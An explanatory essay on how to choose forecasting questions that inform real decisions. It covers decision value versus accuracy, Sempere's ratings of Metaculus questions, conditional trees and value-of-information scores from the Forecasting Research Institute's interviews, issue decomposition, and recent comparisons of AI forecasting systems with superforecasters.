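# Choosing forecasting questions that decision-makers need answered

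## What makes a forecasting question useful, and the case that most are not

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting numerical probabilities on future events by weighing the evidence case by case, often where no statistical model would work. A forecasting question is a question about a future event, worded so that someone can later settle it. "Is China going to attack Taiwan?" is too vague. In 2021, users of the website Metaculus could instead forecast whether armed conflict between the two would cause at least 100 deaths before January 1, 2026. Such a question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, such as whose death toll to use or whether coast guards count as military forces. Forecasters use the term operationalization for turning a vague worry into a question that can be settled.

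Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts on the same questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a score of 0.127 for the Metaculus community's forecasts and 0.122 for a more elaborate way of combining them. Forecasters also care about calibration, which means that events they give a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time.

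Much of this practice goes back to US intelligence work. In 2010 IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, started a program called ACE, in which teams competed to forecast geopolitical questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and identified some of its volunteers as superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The forecaster Nuño Sempere recalls in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that the original point was to make intelligence reports more useful, and those reports fed directly into decisions. Public platforms kept the scoring and the careful wording, but mostly had no customer who would use the forecasts to make decisions.

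### What a forecast is worth to someone with a decision to make

Meteorologists separated accuracy from usefulness decades ago. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's consistency (whether it matches what the forecaster believes), its quality (whether it matches what happens) and its value (what a decision-maker gains by using it). The Brier score measures quality. A forecast's decision value is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from having the forecast, and a forecast can have an excellent Brier score but no decision value.

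Suppose an agency can spend $4 million on a stockpile of medical supplies that would prevent a $20 million loss in an epidemic. It should buy the stockpile if the probability of an epidemic is above 20%, since 20% of $20 million is $4 million. The agency currently believes the risk is 10%, so it doesn't buy, and its expected cost is 10% of $20 million, or $2 million.

Now suppose the agency can consult forecasters it trusts to be calibrated. It expects them to answer 30% with probability 0.2, and 5% with probability 0.8. (The average is 10%, as it must be if the agency's present belief is coherent.) If the answer is 30%, the agency buys and pays $4 million. If the answer is 5%, it doesn't buy, and faces an expected loss of $1 million. The expected cost is now 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = $1.6 million, down from $2 million, so the forecast is worth $0.4 million.

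If the stockpile costs $8 million, the threshold rises to 40%. Neither possible answer reaches it. The agency will decline to buy whatever the forecasters tell it, and exactly the same forecast, with exactly the same accuracy, is worth nothing. Running the sum for a few prices gives:

| Price of stockpile | Buy if risk is above | Expected cost without forecast | Expected cost with forecast | Decision value |
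|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 5% | $1.0M | $1.0M | $0 |
| $2M | 10% | $2.0M | $1.2M | $0.8M |
| $4M | 20% | $2.0M | $1.6M | $0.4M |
| $8M | 40% | $2.0M | $2.0M | $0 |

The forecast is most valuable at $2 million, where the agency is indifferent between its options. It loses its value as the figure moves further above or below that point, because the choice becomes obvious.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends partly on how accurately forecasters can answer it. Forecasters who knew for certain whether the epidemic was coming would be worth $1.2 million even at the $8 million price, because the agency would then buy only in the one case in ten where it needed to.

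Weather forecasters call the threshold in this example the cost/loss ratio, which is the cost of protecting yourself divided by the loss you avoid. The meteorologists Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (1998), point out that this ratio generally differs from one user to the next, so no single accuracy score can measure a forecast's value. They also describe a case where the stakes are large but the forecast is nearly useless. Hail can destroy a farmer's crop, but a severe-storm warning usually comes less than an hour ahead, too late to save any of it. The farmer can buy hail insurance, but that choice depends on how often hail falls in the area and hardly at all on tomorrow's forecast. This case seems an important warning for anyone who picks questions by the importance of their topic. Doswell and Brooks concluded that theory would not settle what forecasts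 are worth and that forecasters would have to work closely with the people who use them.

### The argument

The case against most forecasting questions adds to this a claim about what forecasters actually get asked. In full it goes:

1. Forecasts gain most of their value through the decisions they improve.
2. Most forecasting questions have no link to any decision.
3. Asking decision-makers what they need to know would produce better questions.
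4. So the choice of questions, more than the accuracy of the answers, limits the value of forecasting.

The conclusion needs more than the list supplies. It also requires that forecasters can answer the better questions well enough to move someone across a threshold, and that decision-makers act on what they hear. As for asking people what they need to know, there is some measured support: the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* reports that questions from expert interviews were nine times more informative than comparable platform questions, for questions resolving in 2030. (Informative here means likely to shift belief about a larger question, which is not the same as decision value.)

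The remaining claim is that most questions have no link to a decision, and practitioners do make similar complaints. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* criticizes forecasters for spending weeks on exact definitions and far less time on what organizations are grappling with. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, draws a similar contrast in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It describes its clients as asking about novel geopolitical scenarios and emerging risks, where data is thin, while some questions on a leading AI forecasting benchmark concern things like a commodity's price on a given date. But these accounts don't show what share of questions has the problem, which would require going through a sample.

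### Rating two hundred questions

In *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (2021), Sempere drew a random sample of 200 Metaculus questions, gave each one three scores, and multiplied the scores together.

Scope ran from 0.5, for a detail of a single organization, to 5, for matters affecting many nations. Forecasting fit ran from 1 to 4 and measured whether forecasters add anything that financial markets, pollsters or reliable experts don't already provide. Decision-relevance ran from 0 to 4. A 4 meant someone would read the forecast and change a decision because of it. A 3 meant the effect was one step removed, a 2 that it was more than one step removed, and a 1 that the number of steps was unknown. A 0 meant the forecast would almost certainly change nothing. He multiplied the ratings, so a 0 for decision-relevance made the whole score 0.

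Sempere (2021) also published the raw ratings, which cover 201 questions. On decision-relevance, 21 questions got a 0, including the date of the last episode of *The Simpsons* and the number of digits of π that anyone will have computed by 2025. Another 36 got a 1, 78 got a 2, 29 got a 3, and 36 got a 4. One got a 5, which is outside his scale. On forecasting fit, by contrast, 177 of the 201 got the top score. Sempere judged that Metaculus had more or less solved the problem of writing forecastable questions, and he named making forecasts action-guiding as the next bottleneck.

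These numbers support a weaker claim than the one in the argument. Two thirds of the questions scored 2 or below, meaning they had neither a direct link to a decision nor a link one step removed. Only about one in ten had no link at all.

One person assigned the ratings by feel, without asking anybody who might have used the forecasts, and Sempere warned that some were probably idiosyncratic. The top of the ranking supports his warning. Of the ten questions that reached the maximum intended score of 80, three concern armed conflict between China and Taiwan, which seems reasonable. Another is about how many hours before its public debut the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do any mental work that people can) came online, as judged by historians 50 years later. It isn't obvious who would act differently after reading that forecast. A question on animal-welfare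 labels in the European Union reached 80 only because of the stray 5, and would have scored 64 with a 4.

Sempere also saw a tension between scope and decision-relevance. A small organization might change its plans because of a forecast, but a question narrow enough to matter to it has little scope. Questions with enormous scope tend to concern events that no reader of Metaculus can affect. His examples were whether Israel will recognize Palestine by 2070 and when Hong Kong will stop being a special administrative region of China. He leaned toward thinking such questions worthless. He suggested asking closely relevant questions for small organizations willing to listen or, if the audience grows, asking large questions that change small decisions for many people.

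I think the reasoning about large events goes too far if it requires influence over the event. The agency with the stockpile can't stop the epidemic, but it can use a forecast to prepare. Sempere partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that such forecasts might help people decide whether to emigrate. His top scores for the Taiwan questions also make sense only if being able to prepare is enough.

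He then put a price on the whole platform. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each of the ten top questions were worth $2,000 a year. Metaculus had 1,818 questions with more than ten predictions, about nine times his sample, which implies some 91 top questions worth about $182,000 a year. Assuming that the best questions account for 80% of the total value, he divided by 0.8 and arrived at roughly $225,000 a year. (Without the stray 5 it would be nearer $205,000, which is well within the noise.)

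The estimate depends almost entirely on the $2,000 figure, which nothing in the ratings supports. That figure is also an average over questions whose true values probably differ enormously. The imaginary stockpile decision alone was worth $400,000, more than the estimate for all of Metaculus in a year. The estimate would be far too low if even one or two real decisions of that size depended on a Metaculus forecast, and too high if none did. Sempere had a more modest use for the number. Metaculus had sought funding from the effective altruism community (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), and he proposed that the community estimate what the questions were worth to it and pay that amount, as an incentive to write better ones.

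He cautioned that the work was rough, that counting steps to a decision may be a bad proxy for indirect effects, and that multiplying the scores is crude. He noted that, with equal fit, a question scoring 3 for relevance and 1 for scope might be worth more than one scoring 1 for relevance and 3 for scope, though the products are identical.

### Forecasts without a context

Two years later, Sempere gave a more general diagnosis and applied it to AI. He argued that forecasting loses value when it is "decontextualized" and gains value when someone commissions it to inform a specific decision.

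His example is a person thinking of founding a startup, who would want to know how often startups succeed, how often new businesses in general succeed, how the startups of friends and acquaintances have fared, and how often they themselves succeed at things. They would also want to break the path to success into steps and estimate the probability of each. They could then estimate the spread of likely earnings, compare it with staying in a job, and choose. None of these questions is especially interesting alone, but they are useful because together they inform the choice.

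Against this he set the opening questions of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress:

- How many papers on natural language processing will appear on the preprint server arXiv between January 2021 and January 2030?
- What share of US GDP will software and information services contribute in the last quarter of 2030?
- How much graphics performance per dollar will the best available chip offer on certain dates?

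He complained that these might add to an overall understanding of the field but don't connect to any upcoming decision. He proposed asking instead whether a particular AI safety research agenda will succeed, whether the safety organizations that got grants before will get them again, and how Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving) will come to judge its own grants in AI safety. He admitted that his questions might be worse forecasting questions.

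The same essay mostly lists reasons why the questions people most want answered are hard to ask. His colleague Misha Yagudin could recall at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI". Even a simple term like "leading lab" needs a definition that still works when a new competitor appears. Some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late for the answer to help.

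Forecasts can also become harder to check the more useful they are. If forecasters put a high probability on a disaster and someone responds by preventing it, the forecasters look wrong. They could instead forecast what would happen if nobody acted, but once somebody does act, nobody can settle that question. Tying questions to decisions can therefore take away some of the ability to check the answers, which was the main attraction of forecasting tournaments.

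Sempere's own work from the same period shows how hard the advice is to follow. Open Philanthropy commissioned Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of questions, because it wanted more accurate models of future AI progress. The list rates questions from one to three stars by importance and marks many of the three-star ones with a next step: put them in a forecasting tournament, make a quick numerical estimate, commission longer research, gather data, or hand them to a forecasting group when nobody could settle them cleanly. For awkward cases, it proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would settle questions by its best judgment.

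This list is a sensible way to inform a research program, but most of its questions aren't tied to a decision. The number of machine learning papers on arXiv has two stars, and the computing power per dollar of Nvidia's best chip has three. One of the few questions built around an explicit spending choice is how many researchers would leave AI capabilities work if an organization got $50 million to help them find other jobs, and it has only one star. A funder trying to understand a fast-moving field may well be right to rank questions this way. If so, general understanding is worth paying for, and the argument that most forecasting questions aren't useful has to account for that.

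### What the other questions are good for

Sempere acknowledged that a question could be useful in several ways without directly changing a decision. Some of these weaken the argument more than others do.

One reason to ask interesting questions is that they attract people. He thought interest was necessary for building a community of forecasters, which might be very useful later. This is a good reason for a platform to host questions about *The Simpsons*, but it justifies them as training, and the benefit comes when the community turns to questions that matter to someone. Sempere observed in 2023 that hobbyist forecasters tend to drop out as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. He also observed that Metaculus's scoring had rewarded quick forecasts on many questions, which is poor practice for questions that need research.

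Trivial questions can also show who forecasts well. For that purpose, there should be many questions that resolve soon, but they don't need to bear on a decision. Testing AI systems also takes large numbers of diverse and difficult questions, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. A track record can then inform decisions indirectly, such as whom to hire or whose forecast to believe. Sempere knew of a few people at effective altruist organizations whose work at Metaculus had helped their careers.

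Easy questions can be defended as a test of skill, but only if that skill carries over to the useful questions. Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. There is about a two-in-three chance that 20 years pass without the catastrophe, and during that time the forecaster who said 0% has the better Brier score. Even over a typical 50-year stretch with one catastrophe, the squared errors add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who was right about the risk and 1.00 for the one who ignored it. A record built on ordinary questions would barely distinguish the two, but an agency deciding whether to stockpile needs to tell them apart. Sempere bluntly rejected one version of this defense, that oddly specific questions about arXiv papers are valuable because they reveal how accurate other AI forecasts are.

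The reply that forecasts improve general understanding is the hardest of these to dismiss. Most decisions draw on many beliefs, and few people could name the one that made the difference. A good history of the Middle East is useful even if no diplomat can point to a cable it changed, and it seems unfair to ask more of a forecast. Sempere himself gave the example of a Metaculus question on whether the US would ban livestock farming by 2041, which made it clear that some claims by an animal rights group were badly overconfident. A donor who noticed this might give differently years later, with the forecast as one of several reasons. Sempere's scale gives some credit for such influence, but less the more indirect it is. But a forecast that indirectly influences many people could matter more than one that could inform a decision directly but that nobody uses.

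Still, this reply doesn't justify every question that someone finds interesting. A forecast that improves understanding should change someone's beliefs about something larger than itself, and a question about the number of arXiv papers in 2030 has to meet that standard too. Sempere thought Metaculus could conceivably be valuable even if no particular question was, though he said this would surprise him. He had to guess at the link between a question and a decision, but a researcher can ask people to estimate how much an answer would change their beliefs before the question resolves.

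## Drawing questions out by interview and scoring them

After his team won IARPA's forecasting tournament, Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that tournaments had focused so heavily on accuracy that nobody had an explicit incentive to write good questions. He said some critics would compare this to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. Researchers had good measures of accuracy but much weaker measures of question quality.

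He described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Nobody can dispute the answer to a rigorous question once its date has passed. Policymakers care about relevant questions, such as whether the eurozone is stable, but these are too broad to settle. He proposed using question clusters, sets of small, rigorous questions whose answers each shift the odds a little on a big one. To learn whether China will become more aggressive, he suggested asking about clashes with Japan over disputed islands, attempts to block US naval forces in the Western Pacific, moves against the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal, drone sales and defense spending.

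The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events might have separate causes and not add up to an aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and said each answer would only shift the debate toward one side or the other. People on opposite sides could state in advance how likely each event is if their own view is right and if the other side's is. If hawks give a clash a 30% probability and doves give it 10%, a clash should triple an onlooker's odds that the hawks are right.

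Robert Axelrod, another political scientist at the seminar, thought clusters would help but complained that Tetlock hadn't yet addressed what anyone might do about the situation.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed arranging the questions in conditional trees. Each tree ends in an ultimate question, which is large and often distant. The questions before it, called cruxes, are nearer-term ones whose answers would change someone's belief about the ultimate question. In their hypothetical example, the chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. Whether the Red Sox win the World Series is not a crux, because the chance of that growth is 15% either way.

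Karger and colleagues scored each crux with an "Evidence Ratio", which is the gap between forecasters' average answers if the crux happens and if it doesn't, divided by the typical spread of their answers within each case. The ratio leaves out how likely the crux is, so a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo could score very well as a crux for nuclear extinction even though its probability may be below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but barely change the long-run risk. Karger and colleagues gave both examples in a footnote and told question writers to aim somewhere in between. A later score includes the crux's probability.

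### An hour with an expert

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group to which Tetlock and Karger belong, tried conditional trees on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each:

1. The interviewer explains the exercise and mentions a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview produces one of the most valuable questions.
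2. The interviewer asks for the probability of the ultimate question, which is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. A rough number is fine, but "very likely if we do nothing" is not, because it depends on a condition.
3. The interviewee brainstorms events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event must be at least 10% likely.
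4. The interviewer reads the list back. The interviewee picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", and adds detail.
5. The interviewee supposes that this crux has happened and gives a new probability of extinction.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, usually following a path of increasing risk.

Staff wrote the resolution criteria afterwards, so the experts didn't have to. They drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where it would resolve the wrong way. They also moved thresholds when an answer seemed too predictable.

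This step can change a question considerably. One expert's crux was that an extinction-level virus is physically possible and that small actors have the technology to make one. The finished question is whether, by 2030, at least 60% of an expert panel will think such a pathogen is or will be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% will think someone could make it for under $5 million in that time. Forecasters can settle this version, but it is about what experts expect rather than what small actors can do.

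The researchers reported that they often ran out of time. Their preset dates also came too late for people who expected AI to advance quickly, so they began letting interviewees choose their own dates. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't stick to the format, and staff sometimes couldn't turn what they said into questions.

Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over likelier, duller ones, and the researchers suspected that their own technique encouraged this. Beyond setting the 10% minimum, they had failed to ask how likely each crux was. Without an estimate, an interviewer can't tell a useful crux from one that is only frightening. The script the Institute published for others includes this question.

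### Measuring informativeness

The Institute calls a crux's informativeness its "value of information". Write U for the ultimate question resolving yes and c for the crux resolving yes. The formula is:

P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question whose probability moves from q to p, it is p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)), in bits. The formula averages the shift over the two answers, weighting each by its new probability.

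Someone who already thinks U is nearly certain or nearly impossible has little left to learn, so the Institute divides the result by the entropy of U, the number of bits that person would expect to gain from learning the outcome of U. This expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum.

Suppose the agency in the previous section's stockpile example puts the risk of an epidemic at 10%. The crux is whether a new virus starts to spread between people abroad, which the agency thinks is 20% likely. The risk rises to 30% if that happens and falls to 5% if it doesn't.

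- Moving from 10% to 30% is a divergence of 0.222 bits.
- Moving from 10% to 5% is a divergence of 0.024 bits.
- The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits.
- The entropy of a 10% risk is 0.469 bits, so the crux scores about 13.6% of the maximum.

This calculation leaves out the price of the stockpile. The crux scores 13.6% whether the stockpile costs $4 million or $8 million, but it is worth $0.4 million to the agency at the lower price and nothing at the higher one. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that if the ultimate question has a strong bearing on present policy, its cruxes must be relevant to policy too, in proportion to how likely they are and how strongly they bear on the ultimate question. The stockpile is a counterexample, since the crux is useless at the higher price.

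The score also assumes that someone learns the crux's answer, whereas a forecast gives only its probability. Suppose the agency expects forecasters to put the crux at either 40% or 10%. Its estimate of the epidemic risk would then become 15% or 7.5%. By the same formula, learning the forecast scores about 2% of the maximum, roughly a seventh of the score for learning the answer. Neither risk estimate reaches the 20% at which the agency would buy a $4 million stockpile. Forecasters would have to put the crux above 60% for the agency to buy it.

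High-scoring cruxes may therefore be more useful as warning signs than as questions to forecast. An agency gets the full benefit of a crux if it can wait for the answer, but only whatever the forecast adds if it has to decide this month.

Thinking about a crux can also change someone's mind before the crux resolves. Rajashree Agrawal and a co-author give an example in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. A person first gives the ultimate question a 10% probability, then works through one crux and finds that their answers imply 13%. Agrawal and the co-author don't force the two numbers to agree. They treat the shift as a sign that the crux is informative.

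This seems to mix what a person gains from thinking about the crux with what they gain from learning the answer. A person who moves from 10% to 13% whichever way the crux resolves has gained nothing from the answer, yet the formula would still give that crux 1.4% of the maximum, a high score by the standards of the Institute's study. The Institute's main survey asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), from which P(U|not c) follows, so its scores don't have this problem.

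### What the 2024 study found

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute judging each one. The Institute then ran a survey on a smaller set, with about 20 minutes for each question. Seven of the eight raters later took part in a second survey, which added more questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform. In all, the Institute compared 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the platforms.

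Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant (p = .10).

| Question | Source | Average score, % of maximum |
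|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34 |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, housing or similar, by 2030 | Interview | 3.55 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.68 |
| Best platform question, on success in aligning superhuman AI | Platform | 0.28 |
| AI autonomously buys goods and services on a large scale, by 2030 | Interview | 0.02 |
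| A language model's success at chess | Platform | 0.00 |

The interview questions also covered different subjects from the platform questions. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on interview questions and 7% of those on platform questions. One staff member compared 31 experts' ideas about alignment (making AI systems act as intended) with the platform questions, and judged that the platform questions wholly or mostly covered only two of the ideas.

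The interview questions had several advantages in the comparison. The Institute chose platform questions by the number of people who had forecast them, and people often forecast a question because it matters in itself or is fun. A search of the same platforms for informative questions might have found better ones. Most of the interview questions had also been screened, and nine of the 13 were included largely because they had done well in the screening. Two others, drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening, scored 0.02% and 0.26%, below the best two platform questions. The result is therefore better evidence for interviewing and then screening than for interviewing alone.

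With so few raters, one person can also give a question a high average score. The question about AI shutting people out of voting or banking averaged 3.55%, mostly because one rater scored it at 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that rater, the average would be about 0.5%, still higher than the score of any platform question. Two months earlier, in the snap round, the same rater's answers had given the question a score of only 1.8%.

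Other scores changed just as much. Every rater gave the question on deep-learning revenue a zero in the snap judgments, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the slower survey. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the two rounds was 0.03. For the later-dated questions it was 0.99, though the same question came top both times because of one extreme rater. Some change is reasonable when people have 20 minutes to think instead of one, but a near-zero correlation makes the exact ranking of the 2030 questions hard to trust.

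Raters also may not change their minds in the way they predict. They often struggled to give consistent answers. For example, a rater who gives a crux a 10% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if the crux occurs, can't also put the overall chance of extinction at 0.1%, because it must be at least 0.5%. The survey caught such errors and asked for revisions, but coherent answers can still be poor predictions of one's own behavior. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists and superforecasters barely moved each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Events may still persuade people who are unmoved by arguments. The Institute suggests asking the raters again once the 2030 questions have resolved, which would directly test whether their views changed as they had predicted.

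Even the direction of an update can be uncertain. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary asked why experts thought a "warning shot", an early and alarming AI failure, would make extinction more likely, when it might also frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. They added that in another of their projects, a similar group had expected warning shots that killed many people or did great damage to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

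Another worry is that the question at the top of the table would resolve too late to warn governments. Once an AI had killed a million people and the world had failed to respond, most governments would already know there was a problem. The formula gives high scores to events close to the catastrophe but does not account for how much time they leave to act. A less dramatic indicator that resolves early could be more useful to a policymaker despite a lower score.

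### Whose beliefs the questions should move

Eleven experts who were more worried about AI also rated some of the questions, and they often disagreed with the superforecasters. The experts gave their highest score, 14.7%, to a question on whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. The superforecasters gave it 0.37%. On average the experts put the risk of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%, so it makes sense that different events would sway them. The samples are too small to conclude much about experts in general, but a question can clearly be more informative to some people than to others.

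It may also be hard to guess what someone else needs to know. Before the experts rated any questions, five people who knew their views well tried to pick the ones the experts would find informative. For questions resolving by 2030, these picks correlated negatively with the scores the experts later gave. One question, drawn at random from the bottom half of the guesses, came second in the experts' scores. For questions resolving later, the guesses were moderately good. This is weak evidence because only four to six experts rated each question, but it favors asking people directly.

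If the previous section is right, the people to ask are those with decisions to make. The Institute instead asked specialists and forecasters it found through its funders and its own contacts. It didn't seek a representative sample because it wanted to test the method, and 13 of the 21 specialists put the risk of extinction above 10%. The study doesn't show whether an official or a grantmaker would find these questions informative or change a decision because of them.

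The amount of work required is another obstacle. The project involved 24 interviews and writing 75 questions, and rating just the 13 questions in the slower survey would have taken eight raters about 35 hours at the suggested pace. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. The Institute recommends writing only one or two questions per interview in future and suggests that language models could do some of the work.

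### Starting from a client's concern

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a cheaper procedure that begins with a broad "strategic issue" someone wants to understand. The forecasting company Cultivate Labs developed it from techniques that US intelligence analysts use, and it draws on a proposal by Tetlock and Peter Scoblic to combine forecasting with scenario planning. Analysts list the drivers that directly influence the issue, divide these into sub-drivers if necessary, and look for signals, which are events or measurements that show where a driver is heading. They then write forecasting questions about the signals. Tetlock's China example might break down like this:

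- **Strategic issue:** Will China become more aggressive toward its neighbors?
- **Driver:** China's territorial disputes at sea.
- **Sub-driver:** The dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea.
- **Signal:** Armed clashes near the islands.
- **Forecasting question:** Will a clash between Chinese and Japanese forces near the islands kill anyone before January 1, 2028?

After the forecasts are made, analysts and subject experts recombine them into a dashboard, a report or an index. The RAND Forecasting Initiative calls this "recomposition". Levi's objection applies here too, because someone has to judge how much a clash over islands reveals about China in general, and how much it adds to the evidence from other signals.

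Conditional trees can quantify that judgment, but they require many forecasts. Scores for single questions can't simply be added, since two cruxes may provide much the same information. To combine four cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute had to ask superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers. The superforecasters thought extinction would be about 11 times as likely as in their current forecast if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as likely if none did.

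Issue decomposition has the advantage of starting with something a client cares about. But the Initiative's guide gives no evidence that the resulting questions are more informative than others, or that they help clients make better decisions. The issue also may not bear on any decision the client faces. A client may care a great deal about China's intentions but have nothing to decide that depends on a clash near the islands.

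An interview could begin with the decision the client faces. For the stockpile, the interviewer would ask what the agency could do and what each option costs, and work out the threshold for buying. They would then look for nearer events that could move the agency's estimate past that threshold. They would keep the new virus at $4 million but drop it at $8 million. This adds only a few questions to the Institute's script, but the client has to name the options and say what would change their mind, and some officials may be unable to.

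## AI systems that answer questions and AI systems that write them

When forecasts are slow and expensive, a client can ask only a few questions, but AI has made them faster and cheaper. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander read about a philanthropic project to end the common cold and asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording.

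If AI can answer forecasting questions this easily, choosing the questions looks like the bottleneck, but only if the answers are good and AI can't choose the questions just as easily.

### How good the answers are

Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting systems, or bots, before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score for each season. A negative score means the professionals did better, and 0 is a tie.

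| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but in neither 2026 season. The best professionals are still ahead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in the spring tournament, so the bots can't have caught up by copying them.

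The other main comparison is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. By July, a system from Cassi AI had passed the superforecasters on those questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

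However, superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the Institute extrapolates from those answers. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the comparison, but the Institute lists the same caveat. Metaculus's result doesn't have this weakness, since its professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

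### Why a good score may not carry over

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe ways a benchmark score can mislead. Some apply only to tests on past events. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model a question written in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the model knows that the researcher can already grade its answer, it can deduce that the answer is no. Search engines can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Live tournaments avoid these problems because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

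Copying is harder to rule out on ForecastBench, where forecasters see the current price for each market question and can repeat it. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by August 11, 2026, none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Someone with a new question about their own organization usually has no market price to start from.

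The questions also don't represent well what people need to know. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 ForecastBench questions and found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Of 914 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, 468 were about sports.

Average scores can also rank the less useful forecaster higher. Suppose half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% to every toss-up gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the toss-ups, and gets about 0.1. The second has the better score, though the agency with the epidemic stockpile would be much better off with the first. Paleka and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that any of these flaws had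 inflated the results for AI.

A more basic difficulty is that decision-makers often need to know what their own actions would change. Alexander asked both AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. His movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. He was dismayed, but decided that this was probably not the kind of question such systems are good at.

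To decide whether to back a campaign, a funder needs two conditional forecasts, one with the campaign and one without. Even a perfectly calibrated single forecast wouldn't have been enough. A large campaign could be justified if it raised the chance of the outcome from 0.1% to 1%, but not if the chance were 50% either way.

AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested this about a year earlier and found a significant gap. They expected gradual improvement, and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A new benchmark should measure this better in 2027.

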